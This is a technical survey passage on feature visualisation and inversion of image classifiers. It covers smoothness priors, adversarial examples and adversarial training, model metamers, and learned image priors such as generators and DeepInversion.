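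With a large enough C, the relative error stayed between 10 and 20 per cent even at the deepest layers. To see whether such errors matter, Mahendran and Vedaldi checked how often AlexNet gave the optimised image the same class as the original photograph. With a suitable C for each layer, the classes matched more than 80 per cent of the time at most layers. The prior had to be weak at shallow layers for this but could be strong at deep ones. The test is lenient because a class label is a very coarse summary of an image, and even inversions that looked odd to a person kept their class.

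They also inverted 24 photographs from 24 random starts each. For every C except 1, the standard deviation of the error between starts was about 0.02 or less, so the starts fitted about equally well. This figure does not measure how similar the resulting pictures were.

### Naturalness and the human study

Two further experiments tested whether the prior makes pictures more natural and easier to interpret. In the first, Mahendran and Vedaldi made a histogram of the differences between neighbouring pixels for each of the 100 photographs and another for its inversion, then measured how much the two overlapped. The overlap was greatest with a weak prior at shallow layers and with a stronger one at intermediate layers. The prior's strength made little difference at the deepest layers. Some of this overlap is expected, because the TV penalty acts on these same differences and its scale comes from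 photographs.

The second experiment tested 13 people who were unfamiliar with this research or with computer vision altogether. It used inversions of 25 photographs from four stages of AlexNet: the first pooling layer, the third convolution, the last pooling layer and the final layer. Each inversion came in three versions, with no prior, a weak prior (C = 100) and a strong prior (C = 1). In each trial a participant saw two of the three versions and chose the one "whose content is more easily understood". Each person's first five votes were practice and did not count.

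At all four stages, people preferred at least some regularisation to none. For very deep layers they clearly favoured the strong prior.

This is good evidence that a smoothness prior improves legibility, but it does not show how strong the prior should be. The two regularised versions differ by a factor of 100 with nothing in between, and the choices did not include C = 300, the paper's own setting for the two shallower stages. Participants also did not have to say what they saw, so they may have found a smooth picture easier to understand while misreading its content. Even someone who read the picture correctly could draw the wrong conclusion about the network. The result also comes from only 13 people and one network, which is weak support for a general rule.

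### What a small rise in error can mean

The deep layers' tolerance of a strong prior has two possible explanations. The images that match these layers' codes may already be smooth, so the prior barely worsens the match. Or the layers may barely constrain fine detail, so the prior determines it.

The sizes of the codes make the second explanation plausible. AlexNet's first convolution turns the 154,587 numbers in an image into 290,400 activations, but the code at the last layer has only 1,000 numbers. So for any image, there are at least 153,587 independent directions in which a small change does not alter the last layer's code, to first order. The prior alone determines how far the image moves in those directions.

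Suppose a layer recorded only the average brightness of an image. The program could match the layer's code perfectly with a uniform grey picture, so the error would be zero at every prior strength in the sweep, even though the prior had supplied everything in the picture except its brightness.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's weakly regularised inversions show that the codes in AlexNet's deep layers leave much of the image undetermined. If only smooth images matched these codes, even a weak prior would have produced smooth images. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) argues that, in inversion generally, a whole class of images matches a given code, and the starting point, regulariser and optimisation path determine which one is found. In Shu's example, the images from three random starts matched the target code about equally well but only weakly resembled the source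 photograph.

Shu proposes avoiding the search. The method runs the photograph through the network, then works backwards from the chosen activations one stage at a time, using linear corrections fitted beforehand on other images. There is no prior strength to tune for each picture. However, the method estimates what those activations respond to in this photograph, rather than looking for other images with the same code. The corrections also bring in information from the images used to fit them.

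Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, measured more directly how robustly each layer encodes a photograph. They added noise to the layer's code, inverted the noisy code, and recorded how much noise they could add before the recovered image differed noticeably from the original. They measured the noise by correlation distance, 1 minus the correlation between the clean and noisy codes. Their prior was a "deep image prior", an untrained image-generating network that the program adjusts until its output matches the code. Its structure favours smooth images over noise.

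They also ran a control without the network under study, so the "code" was the pixels of the photograph. This control shows what the prior can do on its own.

| What they inverted | Largest tolerable noise |
|---|---|
| Pixels, with no network | 0.32 |
| VGG19, first block | 0.81 |
| VGG19, second block | 0.78 |
| VGG19, third block | 0.73 |
| VGG19, fourth block | 0.40 |
| VGG19, fifth block | 0.11 |

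In the first three blocks, the photograph could still be recovered with far more noise than the prior could have removed by itself, so the codes must contain the same information many times over. In the fifth block, very little noise was enough to prevent recovery. This fits the view that deep layers only weakly constrain the details of an image.

Onoo and colleagues also found that, for images made of random pixels, the tolerable noise was zero at every VGG19 layer. They connect this with what the network has learned, but the prior may well have caused the failure, at least at the shallow layers. A deep image prior resists random pixels, and the first layer constrains the pixels very tightly.

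Comparing images optimised from several random starts only partly separates the network's contribution from the prior's. Where changes to the image don't affect the layer's code, a quadratic TV penalty pulls every start towards the same smooth solution. A strong prior can therefore make the images agree on details that the layer's code doesn't contain.

Changing the prior while keeping the target fixed is more informative. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a paper on reconstructing what people saw from brain recordings, inverts the same codes in three ways: by optimising pixels directly, with a deep image prior, and with a diffusion model trained on images. A feature that appears in all three reconstructions is much more likely to come from the code than one that only the diffusion model produces.

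Flat areas can also be informative. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted only the central 5 by 5 units of each AlexNet layer, the prior flattened the parts of the image that did not affect those units. The remaining pattern was sometimes much smaller than the region the units could in principle respond to. Its size also depends on the strength of the prior, though, because a stronger prior also flattens areas that affect the units only slightly.

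### Green areas and enlarged patterns

Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the large green areas in some VGG-16 inversions to the network, because the smoothness penalty treats the three colours equally. They also report that as they gradually removed the prior, high-frequency noise dominated the pictures, which became harder to interpret.

The symmetry argument works well for the hue. The range penalty, the random starting noise and the jitter also treat the three colours alike. The one exception is the dataset's average colour, which the software subtracts from every image and the range penalty pulls the image towards. ImageNet's average is a slightly warm grey, with more red than green, so it cannot explain a green tint.

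The argument supports much weaker conclusions about the size and strength of the green areas. A uniform colour incurs no smoothness penalty, so only the range penalty limits it. With α = 6, the gradient of that penalty grows with the fifth power of the colour's distance from the average, so keeping a colour 20 grey levels from the average takes only about a thousandth of the gradient needed to keep it 80 levels away. A very slight bias towards green in the network could therefore produce a visible tint, which the smoothness penalty would spread evenly over a wide area.

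Removing the prior does not show whether it causes the green tint, since noise can hide a tint from the eye. A better test would be to average the colours of an unregularised inversion over large blocks. If the averages are also greenish, the tint does not depend on the smoothness prior. It would also help to invert photographs that contain no green. The paper's example is a red fox, and if there is grass behind the fox, the code may have recorded the grass's colour.

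In inversions from a deep layer of VGG-16, a monkey's eye came out about 20 per cent larger than in the photograph, and the patches of an abstract painting about 70 per cent larger. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe a preference for larger objects as typical of this network, but the prior itself favours larger patterns. Enlarging a smooth pattern by a factor of s divides its slopes by s and its quadratic TV penalty per unit of area by s². An enlargement of 20 per cent therefore lowers this penalty by 31 per cent, and one of 70 per cent by 65 per cent.

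If the layer's code hardly changes with scale, the prior will favour the larger version. AlexNet and VGG-M showed less enlargement with the same prior, so the network also matters. VGG-16 may tolerate changes of scale, with the prior pushing them towards enlargement. Repeating the inversion with a weaker prior would test this, since it should reduce the enlargement.

### A procedure for choosing the strength

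These experiments suggest the following procedure for a new network or layer.

1. **Fix the scale of the objective.** Scale the objective and the TV penalty in the way described earlier, so that a given strength means roughly the same at every layer.
2. **Sweep the strength tenfold at a time.** Run once without the prior, then with weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Use the same random starts and the same number of steps each time, and keep the range penalty fixed. The strongest setting should be obviously too strong.
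3. **Plot the fit against the strength**, with the strength on a logarithmic axis. The fit should be the error or activation alone, without the penalty.
4. **Look at several random starts** for the two or three most promising strengths, and try steps of about three between them if the pictures differ a lot.

The shape of the error curve helps in choosing the prior's strength. If the error climbs from the beginning, as at AlexNet's first convolution, the prior should be the weakest one that removes the visible grain. If the error stays level and then climbs, as at the fourth convolution, the strongest setting before the climb is a good first choice. If the curve is nearly level throughout, as at the last layer, the choice has to rest on legibility instead. In that case it is sensible to keep a picture made with a prior ten times weaker for comparison, since any detail that differs between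 the two depends on the prior.

The first step matters because published weights are often hard to interpret without the source code. *Hypersolid* (2026), a paper on learning visual representations, reconstructs images from their codes by minimising a cosine distance, which can't exceed 2, plus twice the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1 and a typical difference of 0.02, the sum is about 6,000 and the penalty about 12,000, so the cosine distance would have almost no influence. The program presumably averages the differences instead of adding them. Anyone who used the formula and weight as printed would probably get a blank image.

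The layer-by-layer weights above apply only to inversion. For activation maximisation, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept C = 1 at every layer and relied on the scaling of the activation. Units in the same layer can differ in how much fine detail they respond to, so the sweep is worth repeating for a few units before choosing one strength for all of them.

### Signs of too little and too much

| Sign in the picture | Usual meaning | Another possible cause |
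|---|---|---|
| Fine grain everywhere | Too little prior | The run stopped before the starting noise had faded |
| Checkerboards or a regular grid | Too little prior | Too little jitter, which removes grids with less loss of detail |
| Broad shapes agree between starts but the fine patterns differ | Too little prior | The unit responds to a texture whose exact position doesn't matter |
| Small copies of one motif with no overall layout | Too little prior early in the run | The layer ignores position, as AlexNet's deepest layers largely do |
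| Flat patches with sharp borders | Too much prior at β = 1 | The unit responds to plain areas |
| Soft outlines and missing thin lines | Too much prior at β = 2, or too much blur | The unit responds to out-of-focus backgrounds |
| Patterns larger than in the reference photograph | Too much prior | The layer responds equally to different sizes |
| Uniform grey or a single colour | Far too much prior | The optimiser has failed, for example because of a bad step size |

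The sweep usually separates the two columns of causes. If a picture is still uniformly grey without any prior, the optimiser is the cause. If thin lines are missing at every strength, the prior probably didn't remove them.

### Transformers and other recent targets

Mahendran and Vedaldi took their measurements on AlexNet and two VGG networks, which date from 2012 to 2014. Researchers still use total variation with vision transformers. *Patch Rebirth* (2025), for example, adds a TV penalty to a classification objective when it creates images from a trained transformer, and calls the penalty a common choice. But the best strength at each layer of a transformer may be quite different from the best strengths in those older networks.

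Onoo and colleagues could recover photographs from heavily disturbed codes in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, much as they could in VGG19. The lower layers of CLIP gave similar results. However, inversions from every layer of a larger CLIP model were unstable and often ended in a single uniform colour. If a TV penalty caused such a collapse, it would need a lower weight. A deep image prior has no weight to lower, so the simplest way to check whether it is the cause is to optimise the pixels directly.

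Zhu and Cangelosi used the Fourier method to compare three convolutional networks with the transformer ViT-B/16. The transformer's pictures were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries, and its first two layers produced fine dots, lines and stripes. They suggest that the pictures are diffuse because transformers combine information from the whole image. This is possible, but the cause could also be the strength of the prior, which they did not vary, or the difficulty of optimising large transformers, which they also reported.

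Zhu and Cangelosi noticed another difference when they altered photographs slightly to change the predicted class. They penalised the alteration's TV with the same weight for both networks. The alterations for ViT-B/16 had a visible grid pattern, which was weaker or absent for a ResNet. The comparison is uneven, because the transformer's alterations could be five times as large. Still, the researchers plausibly attribute the grid to the transformer cutting the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

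If the patches are responsible, jitter is a better remedy than a stronger smoothness prior, provided that the shifts are large enough. A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, the patch width, is fairly coarse, so a penalty strong enough to remove it would also remove much of the picture. Shifts of 0 to 3 pixels would leave about 91 per cent of a wave with that period, while shifts of 0 to 15 pixels would cancel it completely.

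Changing to a newer prior has not solved the problem either. Görgün and colleagues made class pictures for the transformer ViT-L-16 with the Fourier method and with MACO. The transformer put 25 per cent of the Fourier pictures and 44 per cent of the MACO pictures in the intended class. CLIP, used as an independent check, recognised only 2 and 4 per cent, compared with 65 per cent of real photographs. Their own method did much better, but they varied its TV weight only on a ResNet50 and compared the results by eye. They call for a fuller study of regularisation in transformers that covers the individual blocks.

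Such a study would have to vary the kind of target as well as the depth, since the best TV weight in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* differed between raw channels and autoencoder features of the same layer. For one autoencoder feature, strengthening two other priors turned a muddy texture into a clear cable. These priors were random transformations and a penalty that keeps the latent's mean and spread near their usual values. The cable matched the images that activated the feature most, so for this feature the stronger priors made the picture more faithful as well as more legible.

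## What smoothing removes, and whether fine patterns are noise or features

A smoothness prior weakens every fine pattern, whatever its origin. Static alternates every few pixels, and so can fur, feathers, wire mesh and small print. At equal power, the quadratic TV penalty is about 13 times as large for a mesh with wires 4 pixels apart as for stripes that repeat every 16 pixels. A blur of width 1 after every step penalises the mesh about 30 times as heavily as the stripes.

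An edge usually survives smoothing in a softer form because it contains low spatial frequencies, which the prior hardly affects. A mesh has no low frequencies except its average colour, so it fades to a flat patch. Printed text falls in between, since its lines can remain as grey bands after the letters have gone. So the absence of texture in a smoothed image is weak evidence that the unit ignores texture.

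### Units that respond to fine texture

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in an early layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that depend on fine texture. Each responds to a fine pattern on one side of its receptive field and a coarse one on the other. The photographs that most strongly activate one of them include the latticework of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird and the text of a watermark.

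The researchers tested the units with artificial images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They rotated these images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle. The weights show that most of a detector's strongest inputs come from two groups of units, one responding to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones. The detector adds the fine-texture signal on one side and subtracts it on the other, and does the reverse with the coarse-texture signal.

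Eight of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors help to detect boundaries. A change from sharp texture to blur often marks where an object ends and an out-of-focus background begins. The article also reports similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, each about 30 per cent of the way through the network.

A strong smoothness prior would probably give a misleading picture of such a unit. With the texture erased, the optimiser would have to raise the activation in some other way. The fine-texture group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which the article suggests may explain why those colours appear on the textured side of the optimised pictures. Neither TV nor blurring suppresses uniform colour, so a heavily smoothed picture might show a green area next to a grey one, and a researcher could mistake the unit for a colour-contrast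 detector. Testing a range of prior strengths should give some warning, because the activation would drop as the texture disappeared.

### Two views of the static

These detectors respond to textures visible in photographs. The static in an unregularised image is harder to interpret. *Feature Visualization* describes it as "kind of cheating", because the optimiser excites a unit in ways that do not occur in real life. On this view, removing the static makes the picture more faithful.

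Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) came to a different conclusion about adversarial examples, which are closely related to the static. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argue that the tiny changes that fool a network often contain real information about the classes, and that the network has learned to use it.

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

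E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second condition is "non-robust".

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out the simplest case, where the feature measures how much of one fixed pattern an image contains. If s is the standard deviation of that amount across photographs, an adversary who can change an image by a distance ε lowers the feature's usefulness by ε/s. Suppose ε is 0.5, and a coarse and a fine pattern both have a usefulness of 0.3. If s is 10 for the coarse pattern and 0.2 for the fine one, the coarse pattern's usefulness falls only to 0.25 while the fine one's falls to −2.2, so the adversary can easily reverse what the fine pattern indicates.

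Photographs have a 1/f spectrum, so fine patterns tend to have a small s and be non-robust. Goh compared patterns for separating trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the finer ones were less robust and less useful. Patterns that are weak individually can still combine into a useful feature.

However, "non-robust" does not mean "fine". A blur would erase a high-contrast mesh, which can be robust, but leave a faint tint across the whole image, which can be non-robust. A smoothness prior therefore removes some robust features as well as some non-robust ones.

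### Training on wrong labels

To find out whether non-robust features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training photograph until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the altered photographs look ordinary but wrongly labelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

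In one version, they chose each photograph's new class at random. In the other, the new class depended on the original one, so every dog might be labelled "cat", for example. A network that learned from the visible content of this second set would be consistently wrong in the test.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
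| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be 10 per cent accurate. Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet is harder to interpret because the dataset groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine, and 118 of the 203 are breeds of dog or similar animals. Even so, the new networks could have reached these accuracies only if the small alterations contained information that also helps classify ordinary photographs.

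In another experiment, they started from a randomly chosen photograph and optimised it, without an image prior, until a standard network's second-to-last layer encoded it like a different, target photograph. The results tended to look more like the starting photographs than the targets. But a new network trained on these images, labelled with the targets' classes, classified ordinary photographs well. An inversion can therefore contain usable information about its target that a person cannot see.

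Ilyas and colleagues conclude that visualisation priors hide features that are meaningful to a standard network. They argue that no explanation of such a network can be both faithful and fully understandable to people.

### Replies to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images, using only ten features known to be robust. It reached 23.5 per cent accuracy with the random labels, so leakage explains part of that result. Goh compares this with 88 per cent, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3 per cent. With the fixed labels the classifier reached only 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing, so the lower accuracies in the table are the stronger evidence.

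Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such information. He searched for alterations that fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still give the right answer. These alterations fooled the target network 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary adversarial examples.

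Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of adversarial example. A network trained on the ordinary kind classified 23.7 per cent of real photographs correctly, compared with 2.5 per cent for a network trained on the new kind. The second network had instead learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels used in training.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also come from bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks also learn useful features that are easy to disturb. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction between features and bugs, and uses "adversarial bugs" to mean blind spots of one particular set of weights.

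The replies leave the central finding intact, but that finding does not imply that all static is informative. Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to photographs to change the class a network assigned them, whereas activation maximisation often starts from noise, makes large changes, and may target a single hidden unit. Its static could contain both useful features and bugs, in proportions that these experiments did not measure. When the target is a class output, Nakkiran's results suggest testing the image on several independently trained networks. If they also assign it to the class, the pattern is probably not specific to one network.

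Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a further explanation. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed how robust the networks were, and making them more robust reduced superposition. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks, also reduced superposition in ResNet18. If this explanation is right, the static in an image optimised for a unit may partly consist of patterns that belong to other, overlapping features. These patterns would be real features of the network but a misleading description of the unit.

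*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. It argues that adversarial training removes non-robust features from a network, which leaves fewer features to pack together. On synthetic data where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, adversarial training removed exactly those.

### Networks that need no smoothness prior

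In adversarial training, the program searches for the small change to each training photograph that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the changed photograph correctly. With θ for the weights and L for the error, the problem is

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a normally trained one. They inverted the second-to-last layer of both by plain gradient descent, without a smoothness penalty, blurring or jitter. With the normal network, the result often still looked like the starting image. With the adversarially trained network, it resembled the target photograph, even when the search started from noise or the target belonged to a class absent from the training data.

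They also limited how far the image could move from its starting point. A small change to the image was then enough to match the normal network's code closely, but getting close to the adversarially trained network's code required a large change, of the kind that also made the image look like the target.

Activation maximisation gave a similar contrast. For the adversarially trained network, maximising a given unit produced the same recognisable concept from different starting images, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. For the normally trained network, the pictures were mostly meaningless. Jitter and rotation improved the pictures for a normally trained VGG16, but Engstrom and colleagues still found them much harder to read than those for the adversarially trained network. They judged this by eye, without a formal test.

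Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same approach in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* to generate realistic pictures of ImageNet classes. Their pictures had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is higher when a standard classifier labels the pictures confidently and the pictures cover many classes. Their FID, where lower is better, was much worse, at 36.0 compared with BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the pictures' Inception Score is high partly because they are in effect adversarial examples, which can also make the scoring network overconfident. The classifier used to produce them was only 45 per cent accurate, so realistic pictures do not require an accurate network.

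Their method does include a mild image prior. Each run starts from a random image with the same average and pixel correlations as the photographs of the class, so it already has plausible colours and smoothness. The program then limits how far the image can move from that start. Engstrom and colleagues also got readable pictures from plain noise and from a grey image, so this kind of start helps but is not essential.

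Engstrom and colleagues' two networks were both ResNet-50s with the same strides and pooling, and the same optimiser was used on each. Earlier experiments showed that strides and pooling put fine patterns into the gradient, but training evidently determines how much those patterns dominate the finished image and make it illegible. Adversarial training penalises a network when a small pattern changes its output a lot, which removes the optimiser's easiest way of raising an activation.

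The experiments with adversarial training do not settle whether fine patterns are noise or features, because such training should suppress both useful non-robust features and bugs. They also do not give a cleaner picture of an existing network. Adversarial training changes the weights, so it moves the prior from the image to the network. The readable picture is faithful to the new network and may show features that the original one hardly used.

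### Model metamers

Model metamers are images that a network encodes almost exactly like a natural image, although they may look quite different. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made them by inversion from white noise. They deliberately left out image priors because a prior could hide differences between the network and human vision. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the natural image it was meant to match, and encoded the two far more similarly than random pairs of natural images.

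People sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. For all ten standard vision networks tested, people recognised fewer of the metamers made from deeper stages, and were near chance on those from the last stages. The networks still recognised the images. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely less on texture.

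Feather and colleagues also tested whether a smoothness prior would make metamers recognisable to people. They added a TV penalty and a limit on pixel values when inverting a standard AlexNet, and showed the results to 20 people. The penalty made the metamers easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more, and neither made them as recognisable as natural images. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not give the same benefit.

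Some of the noise in a metamer may be left over from the starting image, where the code does not constrain it. A TV penalty would remove that noise, but the smoothed metamers were still hard to recognise, so leftover noise is unlikely to be the only reason. The late layers apparently do not retain enough about shape and arrangement for an image that matches the code to look right to a person.

Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50. Across many networks and stages, other networks recognised largely the same metamers as people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences between images that other networks respond to.

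This is compatible with the finding that a new network can learn from the inversions of a standard one, because training can pick up a faint signal that recurs across thousands of images, even if random noise hides it in any single image. Ilyas and colleagues' inversions also started from photographs, which may interfere less with another network's response than white noise does.

Changing the architecture helped in a more limited way. A version of AlexNet that smooths its signals before downsampling had more recognisable metamers at its intermediate stages, but improved little at the last ones. Another modified AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but its metamers were much less recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were. Adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but not simply by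 making the network more robust.

### How much networks rely on fine detail

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, measured which spatial frequencies convolutional networks are most sensitive to by analysing the image alterations that fool them. These alterations had little power at the lowest frequencies and more at higher ones. Across 11 networks, some trained to match human brain activity, those less sensitive to patterns repeating every 2 to 4 pixels tended to be more robust. A smoothness prior suppresses these patterns most strongly.

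They then tested whether the sensitivity causes the weakness. They trained networks on images that kept their structure only at certain frequencies, so the networks relied more on those frequencies. Shifting this reliance towards low frequencies improved robustness only modestly, even though the shift was much larger than in the brain-matched networks. Relying on fine detail is therefore only a small part of what makes a network easy to fool. This agrees with the metamer experiment, where smoothing the image did less than retraining the network.

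Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the photographs shown to a large CLIP model instead of changing its training. They measured how much the model's mistakes overlapped with people's on the same images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A blur 2.5 pixels wide raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.37. Blurring also made the model rely more on shape than on texture. People had seen each image for only a fifth of a second, and Wolff and colleagues show that the best blur roughly matches the detail human vision can pick up in that time.

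Blurring brought the model's behaviour closer to people's by removing detail that the model normally uses. Blurring an optimised image may likewise make it more legible by removing some of the detail the network responds to.

How much smoothing removes depends on what counts as fine detail. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) objected that most studies of the subject do not divide the spectrum rigorously. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) shows how much the division matters for models that take both images and text. The researchers combined the coarse part of one picture, such as a shark, with the fine part of another, such as a clock, and asked the models what the combined image showed.

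| Boundary between coarse and fine | How often the models named the coarse object |
|---|---|
| Repeats every 40 pixels | at most 1.3% |
| Repeats every 13 pixels | 42% to 60% |
| Repeats every 7 pixels | 93% to 96% |

The same models therefore seem to rely on fine detail or coarse structure depending on where one draws the line between the two. In these tests, patterns finer than 7 pixels rarely determined the answer when coarser ones contradicted them. A blur of width 1 would mostly preserve those coarser patterns, so a moderate prior may be safe for whole objects. It could be badly wrong for early units such as high-low frequency detectors. The risk in transformers may also vary with depth, since *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites work suggesting that their attention layers gradually weaken high frequencies.

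### Which question each picture answers

An unregularised image shows what can drive a unit when any input is allowed. It is the right image for studying how a network can be fooled, and its static is part of what drives the unit. An image optimised with a smoothness prior shows which fairly smooth input excites the unit, which suits a unit that detects shapes but not one that detects mesh or print. Comparing the unit's activations on the two images shows how much of the response came from the fine patterns, but not whether those patterns occur in photographs.

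A metamer tests what information a layer discards. If people can't recognise the metamer, the layer responds the same way to some images that people see as different. Adding a prior would weaken that test. A picture from an adversarially trained network shows what that network has learned, so it is useful to someone who plans to use the network and can accept some loss of accuracy. Its readable pictures are at most a source of hypotheses about another network that is already in use.

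## Using priors learned from photographs

A smoothness prior encodes one fact about photographs, that neighbouring pixels are usually alike. Other facts, such as that an eye normally sits in a face, are too complicated to write as a formula, so a program has to take them from data. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give an update rule that covers both kinds of prior:

x ← x + ε₁ ∇log p(y | x) + ε₂ ∇log p(x) + noise.

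Here p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to the chosen class y, and p(x) is the prior probability of the image. If log p(x) is minus the total variation, the second term is the TV penalty. A learned prior replaces this penalty with a model of photographs. The noise makes the results more varied, but most methods omit it.

Few programs compute p(x) directly. Others start from photographs, search only the images a generator can produce, or compare the image's activations with those of photographs. Several keep a TV term to remove leftover noise.

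### Starting from averaged photographs

The mildest approach changes only the starting image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) suspected in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that optimised pictures of a class often look incoherent because the class contains several kinds of image. A bell pepper can be red or green, whole or cut, and different parts of one picture may come to resemble different kinds.

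Their program takes the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and records each one's code in the second-to-last layer. It reduces each code from 4,096 numbers to two, groups the resulting points into ten clusters, and averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster. Activation maximisation then starts from each average in turn. After every gradient step, the program looks for a similar image with lower total variation, so it combines the learned start with the smoothness prior.

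For "movie theater", this gave separate pictures of the rows of seats inside and the façade outside. The colours were also more natural than with earlier methods, especially in the backgrounds.

The optimiser might only be recovering the photographs that were averaged. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues started from blends of two photographs. The result usually matched the kind of scene in one of them but not its details, such as the number of ostriches. They call the evidence inconclusive. Some runs produced images unrelated to the starting image. For one hidden unit, starting images of a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog, which must have come from the network because neither starting image contained one. Colours and layout that remain from the average are weaker evidence, since they may just not reduce the unit's activation much.

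### Optimising the input of a generator

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator that had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from a hidden layer of CaffeNet. It was trained to match each photograph's pixels and activations, and to fool a second network that was learning to tell generated images from real ones.

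To visualise a unit, the program keeps the generator G fixed and optimises the code h:

maximise a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖.

The gradient passes back through the network under study to the pixels, then through the generator to the code. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, in ways the generator learned from photographs. This makes static hard to produce, so the program needs no TV penalty. It still limits each number in the code to a range typical of photographs, which substantially improved the pictures.

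The pictures showed whole objects with natural colours, such as a single table lamp. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that produced the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated its unit.

The generator produced its best pictures for CaffeNet, whose codes it had learned to invert, worse ones for GoogLeNet and the worst for a ResNet. GoogLeNet and the ResNet are deeper, which may have made optimisation harder, but a mismatch with the generator is an equally plausible explanation. A researcher comparing the three networks through these pictures could mistake such a mismatch for a difference in what the networks had learned.

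### Matching stored statistics

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, avoid a separate generator by using numbers that many networks already store. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel during training and keeps a running record of the channel's mean and variance over the training photographs. Their method, DeepInversion, adds a penalty on departures from these records to the usual TV and size penalties:

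R(x) = α₁ TV(x) + α₂ ‖x‖ + α₃ Σ ( ‖μₗ(x) − mₗ‖ + ‖σₗ²(x) − vₗ‖ ), summed over layers l.

The program optimises a batch of images together, with channel means μₗ and variances σₗ² computed over that batch. The stored means and variances are mₗ and vₗ. An image full of static can have a low classification error and still give many channels unusual means and variances, which this penalty would correct.

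Yin and colleagues measured how much each part contributes by training a new network on the images to imitate the original, then testing the new network on real photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Images used for training | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the class alone | 13.6% |
| With TV and size penalties | 36.6% |
| With stored statistics as well | 84.2% |

The original network's accuracy was 92.3 per cent. Other networks could also classify the images made with the full penalty. VGG-11 correctly classified 80 per cent of the ImageNet images made this way from a ResNet-50, but only 7 per cent of those made with TV and size penalties alone. The smoothness prior evidently accounted for only a small part of the images' usefulness.

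The stored statistics describe all the training photographs together, not one class, so a varied batch can match them as a whole, while a single image has to match the average of all the photographs by itself. When Görgün and colleagues ran DeepInversion on a ResNet50 with batches of 64, CLIP classified 30 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 5 per cent for one image at a time. The method also requires batch normalisation, which standard vision transformers do not have.

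Yin and colleagues noticed that many of their pictures had similar colours and backgrounds. They suggest that the network may keep only simplified information about backgrounds, such as green for grass. But they found that the style changed with the penalty weights, so at least part of it comes from the prior.

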